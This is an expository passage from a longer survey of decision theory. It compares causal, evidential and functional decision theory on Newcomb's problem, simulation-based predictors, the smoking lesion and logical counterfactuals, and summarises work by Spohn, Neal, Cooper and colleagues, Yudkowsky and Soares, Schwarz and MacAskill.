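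Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, questions whether CDT recommends buying a box at all. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer relies on the beliefs he had before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which a choice must still look best at the moment of choosing. Buying box 1, buying box 2 and buying nothing all fail this test (see the table above), so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer profits on average, has no reason to pay on Monday, and does better than an EDT agent.

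If she *can* foresee it, none of his options passes the test. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but would understand someone who said that rationality does not settle the choice. On that view, CDT does not permit the sure loss, but it does not give the buyer a way to avoid one either. Other repairs keep two-boxing and still rule out buying a box. For example, he could use several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Each box might then be the empty one, so neither would be worth a dollar.

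Schwarz is more troubled by a case of Gallow's. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay 60 dollars to swap it for the next one in the cycle, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box he expects her to end up with, 100 dollars in the one after it, and a bill for 100 in the one after that. Suppose she has taken A. If she expects to swap, she thinks A holds the bill and B holds nothing, so paying 60 to swap saves her 100. If she expects to keep A, she thinks A holds nothing and B holds 100, so swapping would gain her 40 after the fee. A CDT agent therefore swaps either way and ends up 60 dollars poorer, while an EDT agent keeps her first box and breaks even.

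In this case, unlike in the Adversarial Offer, it is clear what CDT recommends at the second stage. Schwarz gives the original defence, that the arrangement favours EDT agents from the start because they take an empty box while CDT agents take a box with a bill for 100. That is true, but the contents of each agent's box depend on what the predictor expects her to do about the swap. The two sides already disagreed about whether this makes an arrangement unfair when they argued over the million in Newcomb's problem.

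### What it means for a theory to do well

These arguments all compare how well people do with different theories, but Sjölander complains that decision theorists seldom define "doing well". EDT's and CDT's formulas cannot serve as the measure, because they rate acts rather than theories, and each side would use its own. He proposes taking the position of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, and scoring each theory by the average utility that would result from imposing it.

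In Newcomb's problem, let x be the small prize and z the large one. The score of a theory is then

x × P(agent takes both boxes) + z × (1 − P(predictor expects both)),

with both probabilities calculated on the supposition that the policy-maker has imposed the theory. CDT agents take both boxes and, if the predictor is accurate enough, EDT agents take one. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT, rather than EDT, raises the chance that he expects two-boxing. CDT's score exceeds EDT's by x − zΔ, so CDT does better if Δ is less than x/z. With the usual prizes, that is one in a thousand.

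Sjölander therefore finds that no theory wins in every version of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relies only on facts that the policy does not change, such as people's age and sex, Δ is zero and CDT is ahead by 1,000 dollars. If he is 99 per cent accurate about people whichever theory they follow, Δ is 0.98 and EDT is ahead by 979,000 dollars. A theory on which people take both boxes with some fixed probability might beat both, if the predictor hardly responds to a small chance of two-boxing but responds strongly to a larger one.

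In problems where a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads to, Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT if their followers have correct beliefs. Newcomb's problem can fall outside this class because the theory may also affect utility through the prediction. Participants in the dispute about fairness were trying to draw this distinction, but Sjölander states it in causal terms that both sides can accept.

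The 979,000 is also what a CDT agent would pay for a bond on Monday. Both figures measure the effect of changing how the agent decides while the predictor can still respond. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept Sjölander's scores and keep taking both boxes. She would agree that the policy-maker should teach people to take one box, and would add, with Parfit, that it can be worth teaching people to act irrationally. A critic who rejects that answer has to hold that the theory most worth teaching is also the correct guide to each choice, which Sjölander's measure does not establish.

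## Can causal decision theory recommend one box without any binding?

Most causal decision theorists who would pay for a bond on Monday accept that their theory recommends both boxes on Wednesday. A few deny this. They agree that an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects, but argue that others misdescribe what her choice can cause in Newcomb's problem. If they are right, she doesn't need a bond to take one box.

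### The decision as a common cause

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, separates an agent's act, taking one box or two, from her decision, the state of mind that causes the act. This state is a complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. Causal decision theorists usually leave the decision out of their graphs of Newcomb's problem. They draw one arrow from the act to the payoff and another from the prediction to the payoff, but none between the act and the prediction. On such a graph, taking both boxes is the best choice. Spohn had defended that answer since 1976, but he came to see the usual excuse for it, that the predictor rewards irrationality, as self-pitying.

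Like Burgess, Spohn explains the predictor's success by a common cause of the prediction and the act. Ellery Eells, whose 1982 book Spohn discusses, supposed that an unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision, which then causes the act. He then applied the tickle defence, using the agent's whole state of mind in place of a single desire, and concluded that she should take both boxes.

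Spohn makes the decision itself the common cause:

prediction ← decision → act

If the predictor can read her intention on Tuesday, both arrows are ordinary causes that run forward in time. Her decision to take one box causes him to fill the opaque box and her to leave the visible thousand behind. If he reads decisions with 99 per cent accuracy, deciding on one box has an expected value of 990,000 and deciding on both has an expected value of 11,000. A CDT agent uses the same two figures to value a bond on Monday, but here she can decide on one box without a bond.

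Spohn calls a graph that includes the agent's own decision *reflexive*. To get back to an ordinary decision problem, he removes the decision and replaces it with an arrow from the act to the prediction. The standard procedure would draw the arrow from the earlier event to the later one, so from the prediction to the act, and CDT would then cut it, like any other arrow into the act. Spohn's backward arrow only records that one decision produces both the act and the prediction, not that the act changes the past. He sees no reason to treat the early effects of a decision differently from the late ones. With his arrow in place, the usual calculation recommends one box.

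An EDT agent would reach the same figures, but Spohn disagrees with EDT about smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he recommends smoking. If the desire caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he would recommend not having the desire and therefore not smoking. When an act is correlated with an outcome it does not cause, Spohn counts the correlation only if it comes from the agent's own decision.

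### Deciding again in front of the boxes

In the usual story, the agent first hears of the problem after the predictor has filled the boxes, so her decision seems to come too late to cause his prediction. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one box all along and only discovers this by deliberating. Most people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question, and he thinks decisions can be like this. The predictor could have observed how consistently rational she is and predicted her choice from that. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The account fits Kavka's toxin puzzle better, because there the billionaire explicitly asks for an early decision.

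The statistician Radford Neal, in *When to take one box, when to take two* (August 2026), objects that Spohn's view conflicts with people's freedom to reconsider. If the agent reopens the question on Wednesday, her new decision affects how many boxes she takes, but not what the predictor found on Tuesday. The arrow to the prediction then starts from her old decision, so by Spohn's own method she should take both boxes.

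Spohn's concept of a decision excludes this case. For him, someone who has really decided refuses to reconsider, and someone who expects to decide again has not yet decided. His view is therefore consistent, but if a CDT agent does find herself reconsidering, it gives her no reason to stop.

### The agent as a simulation

In the simulation argument, the agent can decide as late as she likes. A predictor might work by running a detailed simulation of her and watching what it chooses. If the simulation is good enough, it has the same thoughts as she does and believes that it is standing in front of two boxes, so she cannot tell whether she is the person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

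Let s be the probability she gives to being the simulation. If she is, taking one box gains the real participant 1,000,000. If she is not, it costs her 1,000. By CDT, taking one box is therefore better than taking both by

s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000 = 1,001,000s − 1,000.

This is positive if s is above 1/1,001. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that it is 499,500 at s = 0.5. Spohn's agent gains more, 979,000, because that agent's decision is certain to affect the prediction, while here her choice affects it only if she is the simulation. The calculation assumes that a simulation would want the real participant to have the money. A simulation that cared only about itself would gain nothing by taking one box.

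The predictor can be fallible. Cooper and colleagues describe one who tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he simulates the agent and acts on the result. If it lands heads, he fills the box or leaves it empty at random. He is right 75 per cent of the time. The agent's chance of being the simulation depends on how one answers the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without remembering the first time. Halfers hold that waking gives her no evidence about the coin. On their view, tails has a probability of 1/2, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. Thirders weight each situation by how many copies of the agent they expect to be in it, which makes the chance 1/3. Taking one box is better by 249,250 on the first view and by about 332,667 on the second.

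The dispute affects her choice only if the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose he simulates her with probability t and otherwise guesses, so that he is right with probability (1 + t)/2. A thirder puts the chance that she is the simulation at t/(1 + t). She takes one box if t is above 0.001, which corresponds to an accuracy above 0.5005, exactly the threshold for an EDT agent. A halfer puts the chance at t/2 and takes one box only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 0.501.

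### Predictors who could exist today

Neal accepts the simulation argument for near-perfect predictors because, he argues, nobody could predict human choices so well without simulating the person's thoughts. Functionalism holds that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, such a simulation would be conscious and could not tell its experience from a real person's. Neal allows that this might not count as Newcomb's problem, but holds that if it does, CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box.

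Neal defends two-boxing for predictors that could exist in practice. A predictor could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree just by sorting people into categories. Neal's examples combine facts such as whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 centimetres tall and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. An unscrupulous predictor could first run sham trials to learn how people in each category choose, and bribe the participants to say that he had predicted their choices correctly.

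In one of Neal's examples, 80 per cent of people are in a category where 5 per cent take one box, and the rest are in a category where 55 per cent do. If the predictor predicts the majority choice in each category, he is right about 89 per cent of two-boxers but only 73 per cent of one-boxers. If he instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger one, he is right about 77 per cent of one-boxers and 77 per cent of two-boxers. An EDT agent who trusts the 77 per cent figure values one-boxing at 770,000 and two-boxing at 231,000.

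A participant may know something about herself that makes the predictor's overall accuracy irrelevant to her. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a contestant whose predictor asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. She is one, and she can tell from her classmates' comments that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. Even an EDT agent in her place would take both. A participant who does not know her category can apply the predictor's overall accuracy to herself.

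In an intermediate case that Neal calculates, the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time, and the two categories contain 70 and 30 per cent of the population. A participant who knows which category she is in, but has no idea how its members choose, should think the predictor is 73 per cent likely to be right about her if she is in the larger category and 64 per cent likely if she is in the smaller. EDT still recommends one box at either figure.

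Neal's scenarios give good reason to doubt Ahmed's claim that no real person would ever face Newcomb's problem. Neal hopes they will also convince everyone that taking both boxes is correct. A participant who takes one box learns something about how people in her category tend to choose, and so about what the predictor expected, but she does not change her category or what is in the box. She also cannot suppose that she is a simulation, because this predictor does not run any. The scenarios make these causal facts easier to see, but both sides already agreed on them. An evidential decision theorist can still prefer taking one box, with an expected 770,000, to taking both, with an expected 231,000.

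### When beliefs about location are enough

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the simulation argument generalises, that is, when beliefs about where one is located make CDT agree with the *ex ante optimal policy*, the policy with the highest expected utility before any observation. A policy can involve chance, such as taking one box 90 per cent of the time. They evaluate a policy as EDT would, by its expected utility given that the agent follows it. If a predictor relies on the agent's genes, the best policy by this measure may still be to take one box, although a CDT agent would not have bound herself to that policy at any time since her birth.

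A *dependant* is anything whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin. Its *dependence function* gives the probabilities of its acts for each policy the agent might have. A policy is *ratifiable* if, by CDT, an agent who expects to follow it finds no act better than those it prescribes. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that if all the dependants are exact copies of the agent, and she divides her belief about which one she is as a thirder does, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable.

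Cooper and colleagues extend this to dependants that are not exact copies, under three conditions of decreasing strictness about simulations:

- Some dependants behave as if they ran a fixed number of simulations and applied a rule to the results. This is possible exactly when the dependence function is a polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients. Every ex ante optimal policy is then ratifiable for a thirder.
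- If the function is merely continuous, simulation models can approximate it as closely as one likes. Some sequence of policies that are ratifiable in those models approaches the set of optimal policies.
- If the function is differentiable, meaning roughly that it has a definite slope everywhere, the agent needs no explicit simulations. She can weight her belief in being each dependant according to how it responds to small changes in her policy, and every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable.

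However, a ratifiable policy need not be optimal. If the function is differentiable, a policy is ratifiable exactly when its expected utility does not slope upwards in the direction of any act, which can be true of a poor policy.

Newcomb's problem provides an example. Suppose the predictor runs three perfect simulations, which randomise independently, and fills the box if at least two of them take one box. A thirder gives herself a 3/4 chance of being a simulation. If she takes one box with probability p, her choice as a simulation matters only when the other two disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). Taking one box is therefore better than taking both by

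3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − 1/4 × 1,000.

If she expects always to take both boxes, p is 0 and this comes to −250, so she has no reason to change. The best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.9998. This policy is also ratifiable, but CDT does not recommend it over always taking both boxes. Cooper and colleagues give their own example, a prisoner's dilemma between twins, in which the ratifiable policies are to cooperate with a probability of 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. The 0.88 policy is the best of all policies, and the 0.36 policy is the worst.

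Their negative results concern two assumptions, the first of which is that the dependence function is continuous. The function is discontinuous if, for example, a predictor ignores any chance of two-boxing up to 1 per cent and leaves the box empty for anything higher. They prove that there is a decision problem with a discontinuous dependence function in which the only ex ante optimal policy is not ratifiable under any theory of self-location that meets two conditions. The first condition is that if an exact copy of the agent has some chance of existing, she gives some probability to being that copy and thinks that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to do it than choosing any other act would. The second is that she gives no probability to being in a situation that cannot arise under her policy.

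The other assumption is that the agent and her dependants randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues test it with a version of the Adversarial Offer in which the seller simulates the buyer, then puts 3 dollars in the box that the simulation does not buy, or in a random box if it buys nothing. If the buyer and the simulation can toss separate coins, the best policy is to toss a coin to choose which box to buy. This policy has an expected value of 50 cents, and CDT with a thirder's beliefs recommends it.

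If the buyer's choice has to match the simulation's, anyone who buys a box loses a dollar, and the best policy is to buy nothing. But suppose a CDT buyer expects to buy nothing. He thinks that if he is real, each box has an even chance of containing 3 dollars, and that if he is the simulation, his choice doesn't affect his expected winnings. He therefore prefers to buy a box, so thinking that he may be the simulation does not stop him from accepting a losing offer.

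### What remains for a bond to do

Spohn's account makes binding unnecessary only if the agent decides before the predictor examines her and never reopens the question. An agent that firm could have relied on a resolution to take one box. The account also doesn't help a CDT agent if the predictor made his forecast before she was born, because none of her decisions can have caused it.

On Neal's view, an agent needs no bond against a near-perfect predictor, provided she thinks she may be the simulation and wants the real participant to have the money. She would take both boxes from a predictor who based his predictions on height and birthplace, but a bond would not help her either, because he would ignore it. A predictor between these extremes might read people's intentions from their faces or from brain scans and be right 80 per cent of the time, without creating anything that could think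 about which boxes to take. A CDT agent would take both boxes from him. If he were equally accurate about people with bonds, she would pay up to 599,000 for one before he made his prediction.

The result of Cooper and colleagues covers more cases, including some forecasts made before the agent was born. But she must be willing to believe that she might be the prediction itself, even if the predictor ran no simulation. They suggest that she could identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does, whatever it is made of. Their set-up doesn't specify how the dependence arises, so one could also apply it to the smoking lesion. An agent who thought she might be the lesion would refrain from smoking, and a causal decision theorist who rejects that conclusion needs a further reason to treat lesions differently from predictors.

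Even where the theorem applies, a binding device can be valuable. The agent who faces three simulations and expects to take both boxes will keep taking both. Before the predictor started his simulations, she would pay up to 999,000 for a device that made her take only one.

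## How do logical decision theories take one box without binding themselves?

Spohn's agent takes one box because she decides to before the predictor examines her, and an agent who suspects that she is a simulation takes one box for the real participant's sake. A follower of a logical decision theory needs neither reason. She may first hear of the problem after the predictor has examined her, be certain that she is the real participant, and accept that nothing she does will move money into or out of the opaque box. She still takes only that box, because she has a different view of what she is choosing.

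### Choosing an output

A CDT agent asks which of her physical acts would have the best effects. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. They treat the procedure as a mathematical function, a fixed rule that takes her beliefs, goals and observations as input and returns an act. A function always returns the same output for the same input, no matter who computes it or when. Suppose the predictor computes on Tuesday what her function returns when she faces the two boxes, and she computes it herself on Wednesday. She assumes that if her answer were different, his would have been different too, unless he made a mistake. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a discussion published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says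 she should choose the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm."

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, and they may have different designs. Yet someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number, though not certain, because a cosmic ray might upset one of the circuits. When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. They also apply the term to a system that only contains an accurate representation of the function, such as a predictor with a good mental model of the agent.

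Causal dependence is a special case of this. A scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator shows would have written a different number if it had shown a different one. Correlation alone is not enough. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the scribe could have bought a green one without changing the colour of the one in Tokyo.

Burgess and Spohn explained the predictor's success by a common cause. Most calculators on Earth do share some history, but two species that discovered arithmetic independently, on opposite sides of the universe, could also build calculators that agreed. Subjunctive dependence is meant to cover agreement without a common cause as well.

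### The rule

Yudkowsky and Soares write the three theories in one notation:

EDT(P, x) = argmax over a of E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

"Argmax over a" means the available act a that maximizes the expression after it. V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value. P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what she has observed, and ACT and OBS are the variables for her physical act and her observations. G is a graph of what depends on what. In CDT, its arrows run from causes to effects. In FDT, it also has nodes for the values of mathematical functions, with arrows from each to whatever computes or represents that function.

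FDT appears on both sides of the last line. On the left it is the act that the procedure returns, and on the right "FDT(P, G, x)" names a node in the agent's model that stands for whatever the procedure returns when given P, G and x. The agent doesn't need to know the node's value while she deliberates, just as someone can write "let n be the sum" before adding the numbers. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself, so the self-reference isn't a problem.

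CDT and FDT therefore perform the same operation on different nodes. A CDT agent sets the node for her act, which cuts the act off from the procedure that produced it. An FDT agent sets the node for the procedure's output, which also changes everything that depends on that output. FDT also uses the agent's observation x to pick which node to set, while CDT and EDT condition on x. This difference matters when the agent can see into the boxes.

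### Newcomb's problem, the copy and the lesion

In Newcomb's problem, the graph has arrows from the function's node to the agent's act and to the prediction. If she sets the node to "one box", she takes one box and the chance that the opaque box is full is 0.99. If she sets it to "both boxes", that chance is 0.01. Her expected payoffs are therefore 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, so she takes one box. The EDT agent gets the same figures, but by treating her act as evidence instead of intervening on the node.

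The FDT agent knows that FDT agents take one box, so she is 99 per cent sure that the million is there. She still takes only the opaque box, even though taking both would apparently add a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, for her to take both boxes, her function would have to return "both boxes", and then the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. This reasoning does not require her to believe that any signal travels back to Tuesday, and she does not believe it.

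The prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy needs only one function node, with an arrow to each player's act. With the earlier payoffs, an agent who follows logical decision theory gets 2 if she sets the node to "cooperate" and 1 if she sets it to "defect". She ignores the payoffs of 3 and 0 because they would require one function to return two different answers. She therefore cooperates, even if she was copied before she had a chance to rewrite herself. An agent who follows Son-of-CDT would defect in that case.

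In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion cannot change what the decision function outputs for given inputs, because that output is a mathematical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore let the lesion change the inputs. An agent with the lesion values smoking at 1,000 and an agent without it values smoking at −1, but neither knows which value she has. The graph has a separate node for the function's output given each value. The lesion determines which node controls the agent's act, and neither node has an arrow to the lesion or the cancer.

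Take an agent who in fact has the lesion, and let p be the probability she gives to having it. People with the lesion have a 1 per cent chance of escaping cancer, which is worth 10,000, and people without it have a 99 per cent chance, worth 990,000. Setting her own node changes her act only if she has the lesion, so her sums are:

Smoke: p × (10,000 + 1,000) + (1 − p) × 990,000

Refrain: p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × 990,000

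Smoking is better by p × 1,000, so she smokes. An agent without the lesion refrains, because smoking would leave her slightly worse off. Smoking therefore stays correlated with the lesion among FDT agents, unlike among EDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it is contrived to make people choose without knowing what they want.

| | Newcomb's problem | Copy prisoner's dilemma | Smoking lesion |
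|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Cooperate | Refrain |
| CDT | Both boxes | Defect | Smoke |
| FDT | One box | Cooperate | Smoke |

Gibbard and Harper had argued that nobody could consistently take one box and smoke. The last row also shows the difference Nozick asked for between Newcomb's problem and the medical cases. Yudkowsky's earlier answer, that a bond would help against the predictor but not against the lesion, applied only before the predictor had made his forecast. In FDT the two cases still differ on Wednesday, because the forecast depends on the agent's decision function and the lesion does not.

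### From timeless to functional decision theory

Yudkowsky took the main step in 2010 with timeless decision theory, which extends causal diagrams to represent the shared output of correlated computations and treats the agent's decision as one such output. FDT restates this approach as a rule that looks almost the same as CDT's. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, sums up the approach with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

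They also added a case in which CDT rules out the best option by dominance. The man who has an appointment with Death can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo or climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth 1,000 to him, and the climb subtracts 1,001. If he dies on the mountain, he gets to talk with the gods, which is worth 1,501.

| He goes to | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
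|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Each city is better than the mountain wherever Death is, so a CDT agent goes to one of the cities, where Death is waiting, and gets 0. An FDT agent supposes that Death would have forecast whatever his decision function outputs. He therefore compares 0 for either city with 500 for the mountain, and climbs the mountain. An EDT agent also climbs it, because he treats his choice as evidence of where Death will be.

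### Why the bond is worth nothing to her

A CDT agent wants the bond on Monday but not on Tuesday night, because the predictor finishes his prediction in between. An FDT agent's graph still has an arrow from her function to the prediction on Wednesday, because the prediction was an estimate of what that function returns. Taking one box is therefore worth 979,000 more to her than taking both, the same amount the CDT agent would have paid for the bond.

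On Monday, the FDT agent expects 990,000 whether or not she binds herself, because her decision function will return "one box" even if she does not.

| | CDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the bond on Monday | 979,000 | 0 |
| Value of the bond on Tuesday night | −1,000 | 0 |

An agent who follows a logical decision theory treats the prediction as depending on what she will do, both when she considers binding herself in advance and when she later decides how many boxes to take. Binding herself could help only if it changed what she will do, and it doesn't, because she would take one box anyway.

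This dependence can hold no matter when the forecast was made. Levinstein and Soares point out that the forecast could even come before the agent was born. Unlike a follower of CDT or Son-of-CDT, an FDT agent would take one box even then, provided the forecast tracked her decision procedure. If she took up FDT only on Wednesday morning, and the predictor had modelled her old procedure without foreseeing the change, his forecast would not depend on what FDT returns, so under FDT she should take both boxes.

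In Newcomb's Soda, where an EDT agent abandons her plan to choose vanilla, FDT recommends vanilla both before and after she drinks the soda. The experimenters hand out the sodas at random, so there is no arrow from the agent's function to the soda she drank, and vanilla is worth 1,000 more to her than chocolate at both times. FDT thus gives Yudkowsky the single account of dependence he needed, on which both the CDT agent's change of plan and the EDT agent's are mistakes. However, a causal decision theorist can accept all of the arithmetic and still reject the arrow from the function to the prediction.

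### Supposing that a fixed function returned something else

To compare her options, the FDT agent has to suppose that her function returns "both boxes". If the function in fact returns "one box", it does so necessarily, just as 6288 plus 1048 necessarily equals 7336, and there is no possible world in which it returns "both boxes" for the same input. Her supposition is then a *logical counterfactual*, unlike an ordinary counterfactual such as "if I had caught an earlier train", which describes a world that could have existed.

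Ordinary logic can't determine what would happen if the agent's function returned a different output, because anything follows from a contradiction. Once she has proved that her function returns "one box", she can prove both "if it returns both boxes, the opaque box is empty" and "if it returns both boxes, the opaque box is full". Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a fixed algorithm would violate by returning something else, and how that violation would affect other algorithms. They acknowledge that these questions may not be meaningful. Their companion paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), examines one approach based on graphs and one based on proof search.

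FDT's rule avoids the problem by taking the graph as given. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no such method for the arrows that lead out of a mathematical function. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a theory of impossible suppositions. Levinstein and Soares add that FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms, since a predictor's model of an agent is usually approximate.

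Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's function had a different output. People already do something similar when they notice that someone is trying to predict them.

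The comparison with conjectures doesn't support as much as Yudkowsky and Soares need. A mathematician considering an open conjecture does not know which side is impossible, whereas the FDT agent can be almost certain that her function returns "one box". They also say that elliptic curves would have had different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. This example is closer to the agent's situation, because the theorem is known to be true. But an agent choosing between boxes also needs probabilities for what would follow from each choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers an agent who takes 10 dollars and asks what would have happened if she had taken 5 instead. It concludes that people do something in such cases that nobody yet understands.

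William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), doubts that a better theory of these suppositions would give the answers FDT depends on. The laws of nature rest on mathematics, so the nearest world in which 6288 and 1048 do not add up to 7336 might have no atoms, and therefore no boxes. MacAskill calls FDT a promissory note until someone explains which changes the agent should imagine and which she should ignore.

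Abram Demski, who works on logical decision theories, replied in comments on MacAskill's critique. He agrees that the difficulty is serious and would find it damning if another theory avoided it, but he thinks none does. He argues that if the physical world is a mathematical structure, supposing a different act means supposing a different mathematical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about a deterministic CDT agent, who can perform only one act. They think that imagining her act changed while her function's output stays fixed is like imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 when the sum is 7336.

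In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists imagine any such thing. When he asks what would happen if an agent took one box, he imagines that her decision function returns "one box" and that the prediction stays the same. This situation is possible when the predictor is fallible.

### Does the supposition have to be impossible?

Schwarz also asks why FDT needs the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. Such agents could exist, whether or not they follow FDT, so she would be supposing something possible.

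Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They object that the predictor modelled the function she really uses. For the prediction to match her choice, she would have to suppose that he had predicted as if her real function behaved like the substitute, which brings back the impossible supposition.

This answer is too quick if the predictor examined her in person. If she had been a different kind of agent on Tuesday, he would have examined a different kind of agent, which would probably have caused him to make a different forecast. The answer works better for copies with no connection between them. If two species arrived at the same decision procedure independently, changing what kind of agent she is would not affect her counterpart on the other planet, so she would defect against it. Schwarz's supposition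 could therefore lead to one-boxing in the usual story without supposing anything impossible, but not to cooperation between unconnected copies. He notes that FDT already resembles earlier proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier about choosing dispositions.

Schwarz has two further worries about the impossible version. The first is that someone who supposes that FDT returns a different act, while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, no longer has coherent probabilities, because arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. Demski partly answers this in comments by pointing to logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. But so far it has yielded only a kind of conditional probability, which is closer to EDT than to FDT.

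The other worry is how much else changes when we suppose that FDT returns a different act in one problem. If its acts in some other problems would change too, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of what the supposition implied about another.

### Is there a fact about which algorithm a system runs?

Even if someone produced a theory of logical counterfactuals, the FDT agent would need to know which systems compute her function, and MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the machine works out the sum and then reverses its sign, but if people in that country use the minus sign for positive numbers, the same physical machine runs the same algorithm as an ordinary calculator.

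The same uncertainty would affect a predictor's simulation of the agent. She should take one box if the simulation's physical states are interpreted as computing her function, and both boxes if they are interpreted as computing something else. Under a loose enough interpretation, part of the US economy might also compute her function, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

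*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an essay from July 2026, avoids this problem by using neither logical counterfactuals nor a definition of "the same algorithm". The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for a mapping between her own decision process and something in the world, so that their inputs and outputs match after relabeling. She weights each mapping by the probability that it is real, and departs from CDT only if acting on it would gain her something.

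The foreign calculator then poses no problem, because adding or removing the minus sign turns one machine's answers into the other's. Nobody has found a mapping that a person could use to relate the economy to their own brain. The agent looks for mappings by ordinary means, such as comparing code, testing two systems on many inputs, and running randomised trials of anyone who claims to be a good predictor.

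The proposal needs at least one repair. An agent who is already sure that she will take one box from a perfect simulator is sure that the box is full. Using CDT, she would value taking both boxes at 1,001,000, more than the 1,000,000 she gets by using the mapping, so she would go back to CDT. To avoid this, she has to assume that the simulation would copy the CDT act as well.

Demski replies to MacAskill that people need facts about computation for other purposes too. He thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on what it computes, not on what it is made of. Someone who shares this view of the mind has a reason to expect a satisfactory account of what physical systems compute, but he agrees that an account would be unsatisfactory if it implied that the agent's function is computed all over the economy.

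### Predictors who run nothing

Many predictors would not compute or represent the agent's function. MacAskill's examples include a predictor who knows that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and one who has painted the transparent box green because he knows green is the agent's favourite colour. An FDT agent would see these as mere correlations, so she should take both boxes. MacAskill objects that the appeal of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked, and that FDT therefore gives the wrong answer in most versions of the problem meant to motivate it.

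Levinstein and Soares say that if 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour, a blue-eyed FDT agent should take both. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* likewise says the agent should take both boxes when the predictor goes by nationality, and that a Scot who takes only one is making a mistake.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wanted to take one box because one-boxers usually end up richer, since that is still true among the Scots and the English. It isn't a problem for someone who wants to act as she would have bound herself to act, because binding herself would have been as useless here as against Neal's predictor, who sorts people by height and birthplace.

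The objection has more force when a predictor relies on the agent's past behavior. Her past acts came from the same decision procedure, but with different inputs. To know whether the forecast depends on what she does now, she would have to know whether a different output here would mean different outputs in those earlier problems, which is Schwarz's question about scope. The question is clearer for a CDT agent considering a bond in advance, who needs to know whether signing it would change the forecast.

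Demski suggests the dependence might be partial. Suppose a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that having read it helps explain how they choose. If a Scottish agent who read it imagines choosing differently, perhaps she should imagine the other readers choosing differently too. The predictor's statistics would then shift a little, though maybe not enough to change his forecast.

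### When a small change flips the advice

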